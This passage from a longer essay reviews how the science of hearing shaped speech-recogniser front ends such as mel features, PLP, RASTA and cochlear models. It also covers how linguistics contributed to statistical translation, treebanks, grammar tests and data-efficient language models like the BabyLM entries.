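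Whisper, a general speech recogniser about five times larger, also did well on Archi without a special inventory, reaching 40.2% after fine-tuning, but it did poorly on Rutul, at 77.8%. The test sets had 100 sentences or fewer, so small differences mean little. Akavarapu and colleagues also found that the most complicated consonants caused many errors, as a phonetician might expect. But many of these consonants were rare in the training data, and for most of the systems, accuracy on a phoneme depended strongly on how often it occurred there. Accuracy was close to zero for the rarest phonemes and climbed steeply once there were enough examples.

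## Did the science of hearing improve speech recognisers?

The science of hearing did improve speech recognisers, mostly through the rough fact that the ear separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. Engineers built this into the acoustic front end, the first stage of a recogniser, which turns the sound wave into the numbers that later stages use. More detailed models of hearing sometimes reduced errors further, mainly in noise, but seldom by enough to persuade people to switch to them.

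A recogniser's front end has to discard a lot of information. In *Should recognizers have ears?* (1998), Hynek Hermansky, who designed hearing-based front ends, cites estimates that a speech signal carries about 40,000 bits a second, while the same words in writing carry fewer than 60. The rest includes information about the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone. Hermansky thought that engineers should study hearing mainly to learn what people ignore. If listeners can't hear a detail, they can't be using it to recognise words, and a machine can probably do without it too.

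### How to compute mel features

The best-known features of this kind are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. A program typically computes them in five steps:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. It uses a Fourier transform to find how much energy each slice has at each frequency.
3. It adds up the energy within a few dozen overlapping bands. The bands sit at even intervals on the mel scale, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
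4. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which compresses the range between quiet and loud sounds, roughly as hearing does.
5. It applies a cosine transform to the logarithms and keeps the first dozen or so results.

A common formula for the mel scale, with f in hertz, is

m = 2595 log10(1 + f/700)

This puts 1,000 Hz at 1,000 mels, 3,000 Hz at about 1,876 and 4,000 Hz at about 2,146. With a band every 100 mels, a recogniser would have about ten bands below 1,000 Hz and about three in the 270 mels between 3,000 and 4,000 Hz.

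The cosine transform turns the band energies into a description of the spectrum's overall shape. With K bands whose log energies are X1 to XK, coefficient number i is

c_i = the sum over k from 1 to K of X_k × cos(i × (k − ½) × π / K)

Suppose there are only four bands, with log energies of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from low to high frequency. The first coefficient is about 3.2 because the energy falls steadily across the bands. The second compares the two outer bands with the two inner ones, and is 0. Doubling the energy in every band raises each logarithm by the same amount, so neither coefficient changes.

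This last step is based more on statistics than on how the ear works. The energies of neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together, so they are partly redundant. The phonetician Louis Pols had found that six combinations of 17 band energies captured 91.8% of the variation in Dutch vowels from three speakers, and that these combinations looked much like cosine waves.

### The 1980 comparison

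The standard evidence for mel features is Davis and Mermelstein's *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences* (1980). They used 20 bands, spaced linearly below 1,000 Hz and logarithmically above it, which is simpler than the formula given earlier. Two men read 57 strange sentences, such as "Keep the hope at the bar", in two sessions two months apart. Davis and Mermelstein cut 676 syllables out of the recordings by hand, covering 52 words. They built a template for each word from one session and matched it against syllables from the other.

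One rival used the same cosine transform without the mel scale. The others used linear prediction, which estimates each sample of the sound wave from the samples just before it. This amounts to modelling the speaker's vocal tract as a resonant tube, so its assumptions concern how people produce speech rather than how they hear it. The table shows the share of words correctly recognised, with ten coefficients every 6.4 milliseconds.

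| Front end | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mel-frequency cepstrum | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Linear-frequency cepstrum | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| Linear-prediction cepstrum | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Linear-prediction spectrum | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Reflection coefficients of the tube | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Even six mel coefficients did better than ten of any other kind. Davis and Mermelstein thought the wide upper bands helped by smoothing high-frequency variation that didn't matter for telling words apart.

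The study was small, and for the first speaker the advantage over linear frequency was only a few syllables. The recordings were clean, each man's speech was matched only against his own, and the test included no unstressed words, longer words or consonant clusters. Davis and Mermelstein also warned that measuring the distance between sounds differently could change the ranking.

The top two rows also differed in how they took logarithms. The mel version summed the energy within each band first, while the linear version took the logarithm at each frequency separately, so some of the gain may have come from the summing rather than the mel scale. A fairer test would have used evenly spaced bands, as a Bell Labs group did three years later.

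### Adding more of the ear

Perceptual linear prediction, which Hermansky published in 1990, copies several more properties of hearing. It groups frequencies into critical bands, the ranges within which the ear tends to lump sounds together, which widen with frequency much as mel bands do. It then weights each band by how sensitive the ear is at that frequency, and takes the cube root of the energy to approximate loudness. Finally, it uses linear prediction to fit the result with a smooth curve that has a limited number of peaks.

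The number of peaks matters because fine detail in the spectrum depends heavily on who is speaking. When Hermansky trained a recogniser on one person and tested it on another, a curve with only two peaks worked best. The two-peak curve even gave fairly similar results for a sentence spoken by a human and by a mynah bird. But recognisers with plenty of training data did better with more detailed curves.

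Hermansky considered the uneven frequency scale the most important of these steps, and later experiments support that. In *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task*, Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues switched each step on and off separately. Their program received three syllables, for example "ba" and "ga" from one speaker and "ba" from another, and determined whether the third was more like the first or the second. It did this by comparing distances, without a trained recogniser that could make up for weaknesses in the features.

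Replacing the mel scale with a linear one in standard MFCCs raised the error rate from 17.8% to 24.9%. Even the worst version with a mel scale made fewer errors (19.9%) than the best with a linear scale (21.2%). This is close to the clean experiment that the 1980 study lacked, though it used isolated syllables and did not directly measure word error rates.

Other steps modelled on the ear helped less. Cube-root compression lowered the best error rate by 2.1 percentage points, but made no clear difference once the features also included a logarithm. The ear is well known to be more sensitive to some frequencies than others, but weighting frequencies accordingly apparently doesn't help to distinguish "ba" from "ga". It increased errors, by 3.4 points in one comparison. When Schatz and colleagues removed that step from standard perceptual linear prediction, the error rate fell slightly, from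 18.3% to 17.6%.

RASTA filtering, short for "relative spectral", works on how the energy in each band changes over time. A telephone line that halves the energy at some frequency lowers the logarithm of that energy by the same amount in every time slice, so filtering out whatever stays constant removes the effect of the line. The filter also removes very fast changes, which are more likely to be noise than speech. In tests on noisy speech, the best filter kept changes between about 1 and 12 times a second. Speech has roughly four syllables a second, and human hearing is most sensitive to changes at about that rate.

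Hermansky says that RASTA began as "a purely engineering technique", so its resemblance to hearing is a case of convergence rather than another borrowing from the ear. Its benefits were mixed. It worked very well in recognisers that modelled whole words. In those that modelled phonemes, it helped with unfamiliar microphones and telephone lines but could slightly increase errors in good conditions. Schatz and colleagues found a similar trade-off between sounds, with RASTA making consonants easier to distinguish and vowels harder, presumably because a long vowel is itself a fairly constant sound.

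Vocal tract length normalisation deals with differences between speakers more directly, using knowledge of speaking rather than hearing. If the vocal tract is modelled as a tube closed at one end, its lowest resonance is at about 500 Hz when the tube is 17.5 centimetres long and about 625 Hz when it is 14 centimetres long. A person with a shorter vocal tract therefore produces the same vowel with higher resonances. To compensate, engineers stretch or compress each speaker's frequency axis by a single factor. This kind of correction comes from acoustics, but engineers choose the factor from the speaker's recording, usually by trying several and keeping the one that makes the recording most probable under the acoustic model.

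### Models of the cochlea

Some researchers went further and simulated the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns vibration into nerve signals. Stephanie Seneff's model estimated both how often nerve fibres fire and how closely their firing follows the cycles of the sound wave. Oded Ghitza's model counted the intervals between simulated nerve events across many fibres.

Jordan Cohen built a simpler model in the mid-1980s for Jelinek's group at IBM. Cohen, in *Application of an Adaptive Auditory Model to Speech Recognition*, began with 20 critical bands and a loudness scale. Each band then had a simulated reservoir of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals from the ear's sensory cells to nerve fibres. If n is the amount in the reservoir and q is the square root of the loudness, then

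dn/dt = A − (S0 + SH + Dq) × n

firing rate = (S0 + Dq) × n

A is the rate at which the cell replaces the chemical, and the other constants control spontaneous firing, decay and sensitivity to sound. Suppose A and D are 1, S0 is 0.2 and SH is 0.8. In silence q is 0, so n settles at 1 and the firing rate at 0.2. When a sound with q = 3 begins, the rate jumps to 3.2. The reservoir then drains until n is 0.25, and the rate falls to 0.8, although the sound is just as loud. The model therefore responds most strongly to the start of a sound, as real nerve fibres do.

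Cohen put this model into IBM's 5,000-word dictation system in place of the usual 30 bands and retrained the system for each of four speakers. The average word error rate fell from 6.3% to 3.9%, and every speaker's results improved. The search for the best sentence was also faster, averaging 45 minutes per 50 sentences instead of 74. This is the best result for a detailed ear model among the experiments described here, and it came from a complete recogniser with a strong language model.

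It is less clear which part of the model was responsible. In the most striking case, errors for one speaker with a microphone hung around the neck fell from 22.0% to 2.6%. But in another experiment, adapting to the long-term sound level alone had brought that figure down to 5%, and Cohen attributed much of the improvement to this adaptation. The four-speaker comparison changed the bands, the loudness scale and the simulated neurotransmitter together, so it cannot show how much the simulated neurotransmitter contributed.

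Tests against mel features were less encouraging. Jankowski, Vo and Lippmann (1995), in *A comparison of signal processing front ends for automatic word recognition*, used an isolated-word recogniser with a 105-word vocabulary. The mel version's error rate ranged from 0.5% to 26.9%, depending on how much noise the researchers added, and auditory models lowered it by up to four percentage points. When they instead distorted the frequency balance, as a different microphone might, the gain was less than half a point.

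Jankowski and colleagues also explained that some earlier studies had reported much larger gains because they compared ear models with linear prediction, which performs poorly in noise. Lippmann's summary of the same research project, *Evaluation and Analysis of Auditory Model Front Ends for Robust Speech Recognition*, reported that switching from linear prediction to mel features helped more than switching from mel features to any ear model. It added that the ear models' further improvements "may not warrant the added complexity". In the project's first tests on continuous speech, the ear models brought no improvement.

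Seneff's model did better in a narrower test. In *A comparative study of acoustic representations of speech for vowel classification*, Meng and Zue (1990) used a neural network to identify 16 American English vowels, with more than 22,000 examples from 550 speakers. They designed the mel bands to resemble those of Seneff's model and gave every version of the network the same number of inputs, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons. Seneff's model came first both in clean speech, with 66% of vowels identified correctly, and in noise, with 54%.

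These results needn't conflict. A vowel classifier with no access to the surrounding speech depends entirely on its features, whereas a full recogniser can also use neighbouring sounds and its word list to resolve many of the same ambiguities. Features that help identify single vowels could therefore make very little difference to word recognition.

### Why recognisers did not get ears

Hermansky suggested several reasons why detailed ear models had not caught on by 1998, including poor compatibility with existing recognisers. Those recognisers worked best with features that were statistically independent and followed a simple bell-shaped distribution, and the output of a simulated nerve might not fit that description. Engineers had also spent years tuning the rest of the system to the old features, so a new front end that was better in principle could still perform worse in an existing recogniser.

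Researchers also often tested ear models on clean laboratory speech, where existing methods already worked well. Jankowski and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing the models in plenty of noise, and they still found only modest gains. But they used isolated words, so their results don't show how the models might have performed in, say, a busy restaurant.

A deeper problem was choosing what to copy. Most knowledge of hearing came from experiments with artificial sounds in controlled conditions, and people don't use everything they can hear when they listen to speech. Hermansky thought that many ear models faithfully reproduced abilities that had little to do with understanding words. A later lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare advised building in only what one knows for sure and leaving the rest to "the dumb machine with a lot of training data".

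This advice is good but hard to follow. Engineers could be quite sure that the ear is less sensitive to low frequencies, but building that in increased errors in Schatz and colleagues' tests. Experiments on hearing alone could not show whether a fact was relevant to recognising words.

### Was hearing really the cause?

Recognisers that use the mel scale often do better, but someone might have found an equally good scale without knowing anything about hearing, or the improvement might come from some other property of the features.

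Dautrich, Rabiner and Martin (1983), in *On the Effects of Varying Filter Bank Parameters on Isolated Word Recognition*, tested different spacings of the frequency bands at Bell Labs. Four people spoke letters, digits and a few other words over dialled telephone lines. The recogniser got 11.5% of words wrong with 15 evenly spaced bands and 11.6% wrong with 13 critical bands, which is no real difference. Critical bands significantly outperformed bands spaced by octaves or thirds of an octave, which are much wider at high frequencies than at low ones.

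The narrow frequency range of telephone lines probably explains much of this result. Dautrich and colleagues used frequencies only up to 3,200 Hz, and the critical-band scale is nearly linear up to about 1,500 Hz, so the two sets of bands were much alike in the range that mattered most. Schatz and colleagues, who found a large advantage for the mel scale, used recordings that went up to 8,000 Hz, where the scales differ far more. The Bell Labs result therefore shows only that the mel scale doesn't help in every setting.

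Linear prediction beat every set of frequency bands in the Bell Labs test, with an average error rate of 7.8%. Three years earlier it had lost clearly to mel features. Dautrich and colleagues argued that linear prediction adapts to the frequencies where the speech has most energy, while a resonance near the edge of a fixed band can fall into that band in training and a neighbouring one in testing. Their recogniser also compared band energies directly, without the cosine transform. The mel scale's success in 1980 evidently depended on the processing steps that followed it.

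A more direct challenge came from Richardson and Hunt's 1990 paper, *A Comparison of PLP-RPS and PLP-IMELDA Acoustic Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition*. It examined a version of perceptual linear prediction that multiplied each coefficient by its position in the list (the third by 3, the fourth by 4 and so on). On spoken digits, perceptual linear prediction did much better than mel features with this weighting, but only about as well without it. If the method worked because it modelled hearing, it is hard to see why it would need the weighting to beat mel features.

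Richardson and Hunt found a statistical explanation. Their recogniser added up squared differences between coefficients, so a coefficient that varies by 10 units between repetitions of the same sound contributes 100 times as much to the total as one that varies by 1, even if it is less informative. The smoothing in perceptual linear prediction happened to shrink the later coefficients, and the weighting enlarged them again. Together they made every coefficient vary by about the same amount, as this kind of recogniser requires.

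Richardson and Hunt compared weighted perceptual linear prediction with IMELDA, a method that calculates the right scaling from speech data. IMELDA did at least as well. They also found that detailed curves worked best, with an optimum of around 15 coefficients, which undermined the idea that perceptual linear prediction succeeded by reducing speech to two broad peaks, as the ear might. But IMELDA started from mel bands, so their results explained the extra gain from a more elaborate ear model without challenging the contribution of the mel scale.

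Another way to separate hearing from its effects is to derive the design from speech data. Hermansky's group did this for RASTA, using about 30 minutes of telephone conversation in which people had labelled every phoneme. For each frequency band, the group applied a statistical method to one-second stretches of energy to find the filters over time that best separated the phonemes. The filters were very similar in every band. The group also derived filters from data to clean up noisy telephone speech. These strengthened changes at the rate of syllables and suppressed slower and faster ones, much as hearing does.

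The engineers did guide the method by adding artificially distorted copies of the recordings, which in effect trained it to treat constant differences as unimportant. But they gave it no information about the ear. In a 2013 review, Hermansky, Cohen and Richard Stern reported the same pattern for frequency, with optimisation on speech data alone yielding scales similar to those of hearing.

In the talk *Learning* (2018), Hermansky proposed that speech evolved to suit the properties of hearing, so an engineer who optimises a machine for speech will often rediscover those properties. This is plausible, because hearing is older than speech, but it is difficult to test. Whatever the reason, the agreement suggests that the mel scale was a good prior. It gave engineers in 1980 roughly the frequency scale that they could later have learned from a large collection of speech. Davis and Mermelstein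 could hardly have estimated one from scratch with their 676 syllables.

### Filters learned from the sound wave

By the late 2010s, neural networks could learn the bands together with the rest of the recogniser. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2018) replaced the mel bands with the same number of trainable filters and left everything else unchanged. On newspaper text read aloud in quiet conditions, the mel version had a word error rate of 6.6%. The learned versions ranged from 5.7% to 6.3%, and the best of them started from random values. About 80 hours of training speech were enough for the network to do without the mel scale.

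The network learned which frequencies to respond to, but within a design that engineers had developed for mel features. Zeghidour and colleagues kept the 25-millisecond window, the 10-millisecond step, the 40 bands and the logarithm. Training worked much better when they smoothed the output with a fixed filter and adjusted each band to a standard average and spread.

Many of the same researchers then tested the approach on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks in *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues, 2018). Learned filters performed about the same as mel features on the easier test set, with error rates of 3.44% and 3.45%, but reduced the error rate on the harder set from 11.92% to 11.24%. Doubling the number of learned filters to 80 reduced it further to 10.47%, though part of that gain may have come from the extra bands, because the comparison did not include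 a mel system with 80 bands.

Zeghidour and colleagues concluded from their learned filters that the mel scale is "suboptimal" for speech recognition. Their networks learned much the same scale whichever recordings they used and however many filters they had. This scale had the mel scale's general logarithmic shape but put considerably more filters at low frequencies. Earlier networks by other groups had learned similar scales. Hermansky, Cohen and Stern, by contrast, had treated the resemblance between learned scales and hearing as support for hearing-based design.

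Both readings fit the same curve. Its shape matters most in judging whether the ear was a useful guide, and the networks moved even further from even spacing than the mel scale does. The exact position of the filters also matters for building the most accurate recogniser, and the ear was only an approximate guide to that. The small differences on clean speech suggest that a large network can compensate for a slightly wrong scale. It seems less able to do so when the speech is noisy.

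Both kinds of front end remain in use. OpenAI's Whisper takes the logarithms of mel-band energies, with 80 bands in the original 2022 models and 128 in the later large-v3. Voxtral, Mistral's 2025 family of speech models, also starts from 128 mel bands. Both omit the cosine transform, since neural networks can handle inputs that partly repeat each other. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025 for more than 1,600 languages, instead learns its first stage from the sound wave. Companies that sell speech recognition as a service seldom publish their front ends, so it is harder to say what the most accurate commercial systems use.

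## Did linguistics help build translation systems and language models?

Linguistics helped mainly by supplying annotated text and tests of grammar. Engineers who built grammar into the systems usually got small gains, and those gains became less reliable once models learned from large amounts of text. The IBM group that had turned speech recognition into a probability calculation also began the change from rules to statistics in translation.

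### IBM's translation system

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and Robert Mercer spent many after-lunch walks wondering what else their speech methods could do. They came up with translation and the stock market, Jelinek recalls, and the group started on translation in 1987. It kept the formula it had used for speech and changed the letters. The program pretends that a French sentence F began as an English sentence E, and looks for the most probable original:

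best E = the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E)

P(E) is again the language model. P(F | E), the translation model, replaces the acoustic model and estimates how likely the French is as a translation of the English. The group needed a lot of text in both languages to estimate this, and used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in English and French. The resulting system, Candide, eventually learned from about 2.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from those proceedings (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994, *The Candide System for Machine Translation*).

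Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word, so the program had to work that out. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". It first splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. Because "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, the program estimates that "the" produces "la" with probability 0.5, and "maison" and "fleur" with 0.25 each. When it divides the credit again using these estimates, "la" rises to 0.6 and the other two fall to 0.2, while "maison" becomes more likely than "la" as the translation of "house". More rounds continue these trends. Later stages of the model added probabilities for words that move, disappear or produce several words, as "not" produces "ne … pas".

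The group sent its first results to Coling, a large computational linguistics conference, in 1988. An anonymous reviewer replied that the field had recognised the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the proceedings contain a paper by the group, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), so somebody apparently overruled the reviewer.

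ARPA, the defence agency that had funded the 1970s speech project, later paid for Candide and two other translation projects and compared them with commercial systems. English speakers scored each sentence for fluency, scored adequacy by how much of an expert translation's meaning the system's translation kept, and answered comprehension questions about the translated texts. The table gives results for French from *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). Systran and XLT were commercial systems that relied on hand-written dictionaries and rules.

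| Test | System | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Candide | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| 1993 | Systran | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| January 1994 | Candide | 0.524 | 0.638 | 0.781 |
| January 1994 | XLT | 0.554 | 0.786 | 0.851 |

The evaluators changed the scale between the two tests, which makes Candide seem to get worse at fluency and adequacy. On the original scale of one to five, its average fluency rose from 2.9 to 3.1.

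In 1993 Candide's translations were in smoother English than Systran's but conveyed less of the meaning. Candide was somewhat disadvantaged because its training data was mostly parliamentary debates, while the test texts were news stories and articles about company mergers. By January 1994 readers understood more from Candide than from Systran, which scored 0.684 for comprehension, though XLT beat both. A statistical system less than ten years old was therefore competitive with good commercial products but had not overtaken the best of them.

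Pangloss, the ARPA project that relied most on linguistics, did much worse, scoring 0.176 for fluency and 0.377 for adequacy in January 1994. It translated from Spanish, so comparing its scores directly with Candide's is unsafe, but a production system for Spanish scored 0.520 and 0.719 on the same texts. Pangloss's designers had also expected a person to help it with ambiguous words and sentences, and this test allowed no help.

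The group had meanwhile added some linguistics to Candide. The word-based model had to learn separately that "speaks" becomes "parle" and "speak" becomes "parlent", so the group added a step that replaced verb forms with the infinitive and a tense marker. They also added rules that made English and French look more alike, for example by changing "my aunt's pen" to roughly "pen 's my aunt", to match "le stylo de ma tante". In the group's tests on 100 short parliamentary sentences, the number of correct translations rose from 45 in 1992 to 62 in 1993. The statistical models had also changed, and Berger and colleagues do not say how much of the rise came from the rules.

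In *Developments in MT Research in the US* (Wilks, 1993), the critic Yorick Wilks conceded that the IBM approach had done better than many sceptics expected, but correctly pointed out that the purely statistical version had not equalled Systran. But in 2007 Google Translate replaced Systran with its own statistical system, and in 2016 it began replacing that with neural networks.

### Treebanks and grammar tests

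In 1987 IBM turned to the University of Lancaster for hand-parsed sentences for its language model. Linguists there had already built a small treebank, a collection of such sentences. IBM preferred to have intelligent native speakers do the parsing rather than experts, on the theory that their mistakes would cancel out, and the university found local people to do it. Jelinek also lobbied the US defence agency for a large American collection of text. This led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, where Mitchell Marcus and colleagues built the Penn Treebank. By 1993 it contained more than 4.5 million words labelled with parts of speech, many of them in fully parsed sentences.

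Researchers also had to agree on how to score a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. Ezra Black of IBM organised a committee that produced a measure called PARSEVAL, which counts how many of the parser's phrases match those in the treebank. For example, a treebank might mark six phrases in a sentence, while a parser proposes five, four of them correct. The parser's precision is then 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/6, or 67%.

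The treebanks let programs learn the kinds of rules that linguists had previously written by hand. David Magerman's parser, SPATTER, used statistical decision trees to choose a sentence's structure. In 1995 he reported that it clearly beat IBM's hand-written grammar on computer manuals, and reached 86% precision and recall on newspaper sentences of up to 40 words. But the types of phrases it looked for and the annotations it learned from came from linguists' analyses. IBM's speech recogniser had drawn on phonetics in much the same way.

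Linguistics also supplied a way to test language models. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP, a set of such tests that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples each. A model that predicts each word from the previous four got about 61% right, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early large transformer, got about 82%, and people agreed with the intended answer about 89% of the time.

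### Knowing words by their contexts

Linguists had also described a principle that later word representations confirmed rather well. In 1954 Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and three years later J. R. Firth wrote that you shall know a word "by the company it keeps". This idea is called the distributional hypothesis, and it is easy to express in numbers. Suppose that in a collection of texts "tea" appears near "drink" 8 times, near "pour" 6 times and near "drive" never. For "coffee" the counts are 9, 5 and 0, and for "lorry" they are 0, 1 and 12. Each word is represented by a list of three numbers, or vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The cosine is 0.99 for tea and coffee and 0.05 for tea and lorry.

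In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which trains a small network to predict the words around a given word and keeps the network's internal numbers for that word as its vector. Although word2vec doesn't explicitly count word pairs, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed a year later that one version of it roughly amounts to compressing a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. That makes it mathematically very close to what the distributional hypothesis suggests.

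The distributional hypothesis deserves less credit for next-word prediction, the task on which engineers train large language models. The task came from information theory. Claude Shannon generated sentences from word-pair statistics in 1948 and later had people guess the next letter of a text to estimate how predictable English is. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who built an influential neural language model in the early 2000s, wanted to solve the problem trigram models had with word sequences absent from their training data. Harris wanted to use contexts to discover the units and classes of a language, but he did not propose learning them by predicting text. The hypothesis also leaves out much about meaning, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts.

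By the time engineers took up such ideas on a large scale, many theoretical linguists had rejected them. Harris's student Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that probability could not explain grammar. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, and the same words in reverse, which are not. He argued that the two were equally unlikely ever to have occurred in English. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested both on a statistical model that grouped words into classes by their contexts. The model gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

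### What happens when engineers add syntax

Neural translation systems had no explicit grammar, so researchers could add some and measure the difference. In 2016, Rico Sennrich and Barry Haddow gave a recurrent network each word's dictionary form, part of speech, inflection and grammatical role along with the word. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The added information raised the score from 31.4 to 32.9 for German to English, from 27.8 to 28.4 for English to German, and from 23.8 to 24.8 for English to Romanian. A year later, Maria Nădejde and colleagues also had the network output grammatical labels between the English words. Using labels in both the input and the output raised the score by 0.9 points for German to English and 1.2 for Romanian to English.

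In these fair comparisons, linguistic knowledge brought real but modest gains. The gains also required a parser that had itself been trained on a treebank, and most languages don't have a treebank.

Pretrained models such as Google's BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in billions of words of text, benefited less consistently. Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues trained BERT partly to imitate a model that builds sentences phrase by phrase. In 2020 they reported 2% to 21% fewer errors on tasks that involve predicting structure, such as parsing, but mixed results on GLUE, a set of general language-understanding tasks. Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić gave pretrained models extra training in parsing before the final task. The models became good parsers, but the effect on language understanding was small and inconsistent.

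A likely reason is that the models had already learned most of the syntax they could use. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested this in 2019 by looking for a simple transformation of BERT's word vectors in which the distance between two words would match the number of steps between them in a parse tree. Trees reconstructed from a large BERT model this way had about 82% of the correct links between words. The same method recovered only about 60% from a network with mostly random weights, so training accounted for much of the structure. The experiment doesn't prove that BERT uses this structure when it fills in a word, because researchers can sometimes extract information that a network doesn't use.

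### Training on what a child hears

BERT learned from more than 3 billion words, and its successors from trillions. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or up to about 84 million by the age of 12. In 2023 researchers started the BabyLM challenge, which rounds this up to a limit of 100 million words and has a smaller track limited to 10 million. They wanted to find out how people learn so efficiently and whether engineers could use any of the answer (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). More than half of the challenge's text came from speech, including film subtitles, and about 40% was meant for children or suitable for them.

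This is a good setting for ideas from child development because, if they work as priors, they should help most when data are scarce. The most popular idea was a curriculum, which presents easy text before hard text, and 13 of the 31 teams in 2023 tried one. They ordered sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement, including one team that compared many kinds of curriculum with careful controls, but one curriculum produced a significant gain.

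Building in linguistic structure also had limited success. Momen and colleagues entered the competition with a transformer that predicts a sentence's hierarchical structure and uses it to guide processing. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure Building* (2023) reports improvements on some tasks but no consistent advantage over the organisers' standard model.

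The winner in both text-only tracks was a modified transformer in which each layer could draw on the output of every earlier one. It beat Llama 2, Meta's much larger model, on the overall score. But it went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and in the smaller track through its 10 million more than 2,000 times, which is far more repetition than any child gets. The 2024 winner combined two training objectives, filling in hidden words and predicting the next one. Scores that year rose with the amount of computing, so the organisers limited training to about ten passes through the text from 2025 on.

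*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) again reported that curricula were popular and that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked best. The challenge also scored how closely each model matched people, for example in reading times, the inflection of invented words and the order in which children learn vocabulary. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry on language tasks scored 58.3 on them and 8.4 for human-likeness, while the most human-like entry scored 53.2 on language tasks and 31.5 for human-likeness. So a method can make a model more useful without making it more like a person. In the 100-million-word track, no challenge entry beat the best version of the previous year's winner on either measure.

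Making the input more like a child's did not clearly help either. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry using images had beaten the organisers' own models, and that entries that learned from a teacher's feedback did not outperform those that learned from text alone. Few teams tried either approach. Training on speech addressed to children has also had mixed results. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared it with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German and got inconsistent results on minimal pairs. Binyamin (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, found that it helped with grammar when a model learned one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning.

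The 2026 challenge added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe the model that was leading the track when they submitted their paper. They first joined short lines of text into longer passages, which raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8. Then they used a language model to shorten the English passages and translate them into Dutch and Chinese, which raised the score to 48.5. A larger network that worked with single characters added less than two more points.

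The shortening step removed "uh", "you know" and repetitions, which made the text less like what children hear, and the scores improved. The model that did the shortening and translating had also learned from far more than 100 million words. Most of the gain came in tasks for which each model got additional training. On the tests without additional training, which include grammar, the final score for Dutch was slightly below the starting point.

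A separate contest for Chinese had a more encouraging result for the challenge's original idea. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top entries from 18 teams included one that drew on brain data, one that used a curriculum, and one designed around the Chinese writing system. The contest ranked complete systems, so the ranking can't show whether these ideas were responsible for the entries' success.

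### Starting with artificial languages

Another way to give a model linguistic structure is to train it first on an artificial language that has only that structure. A simple example is a language of matching brackets. In "( [ ] )" one pair sits inside another, much as one clause can sit inside another in a sentence. In "( [ ) ]" the pairs cross, which is rarer in human languages.

In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained recurrent networks on music, computer code or brackets, then froze everything except the word vectors and tested how well the networks could predict Spanish. Networks trained on any of the three did better than networks trained on random data. Brackets that matched without nesting properly helped about as much as nested ones, so nesting was not essential.

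Michael Hu and colleagues obtained a larger practical benefit in 2025. They briefly trained a transformer with a billion parameters on brackets before training it on about 1.6 billion word pieces of ordinary text. It predicted text as accurately as a model trained without the brackets, and did better on grammar tests, with a third less training data. The brackets reduced prediction error more than the same amount of extra natural language did, so the gain did not come merely from longer training. Among the artificial languages they tried, one with crossing brackets worked best.

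Hu and colleagues used formal language theory, which Chomsky founded in the 1950s, to help choose their languages, so linguistics deserves some credit. The structure they supplied was a tendency that later training could override, and nobody had to write a grammar of English.

### What do language models show about linguistics?

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2023 article, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Chomsky had long argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate knowledge specific to language. Piantadosi replied that language models learn complex grammar from text without such knowledge. He added that they do so using probabilities and without separating syntax from meaning, an approach Chomsky's school had thought a poor way to study language.

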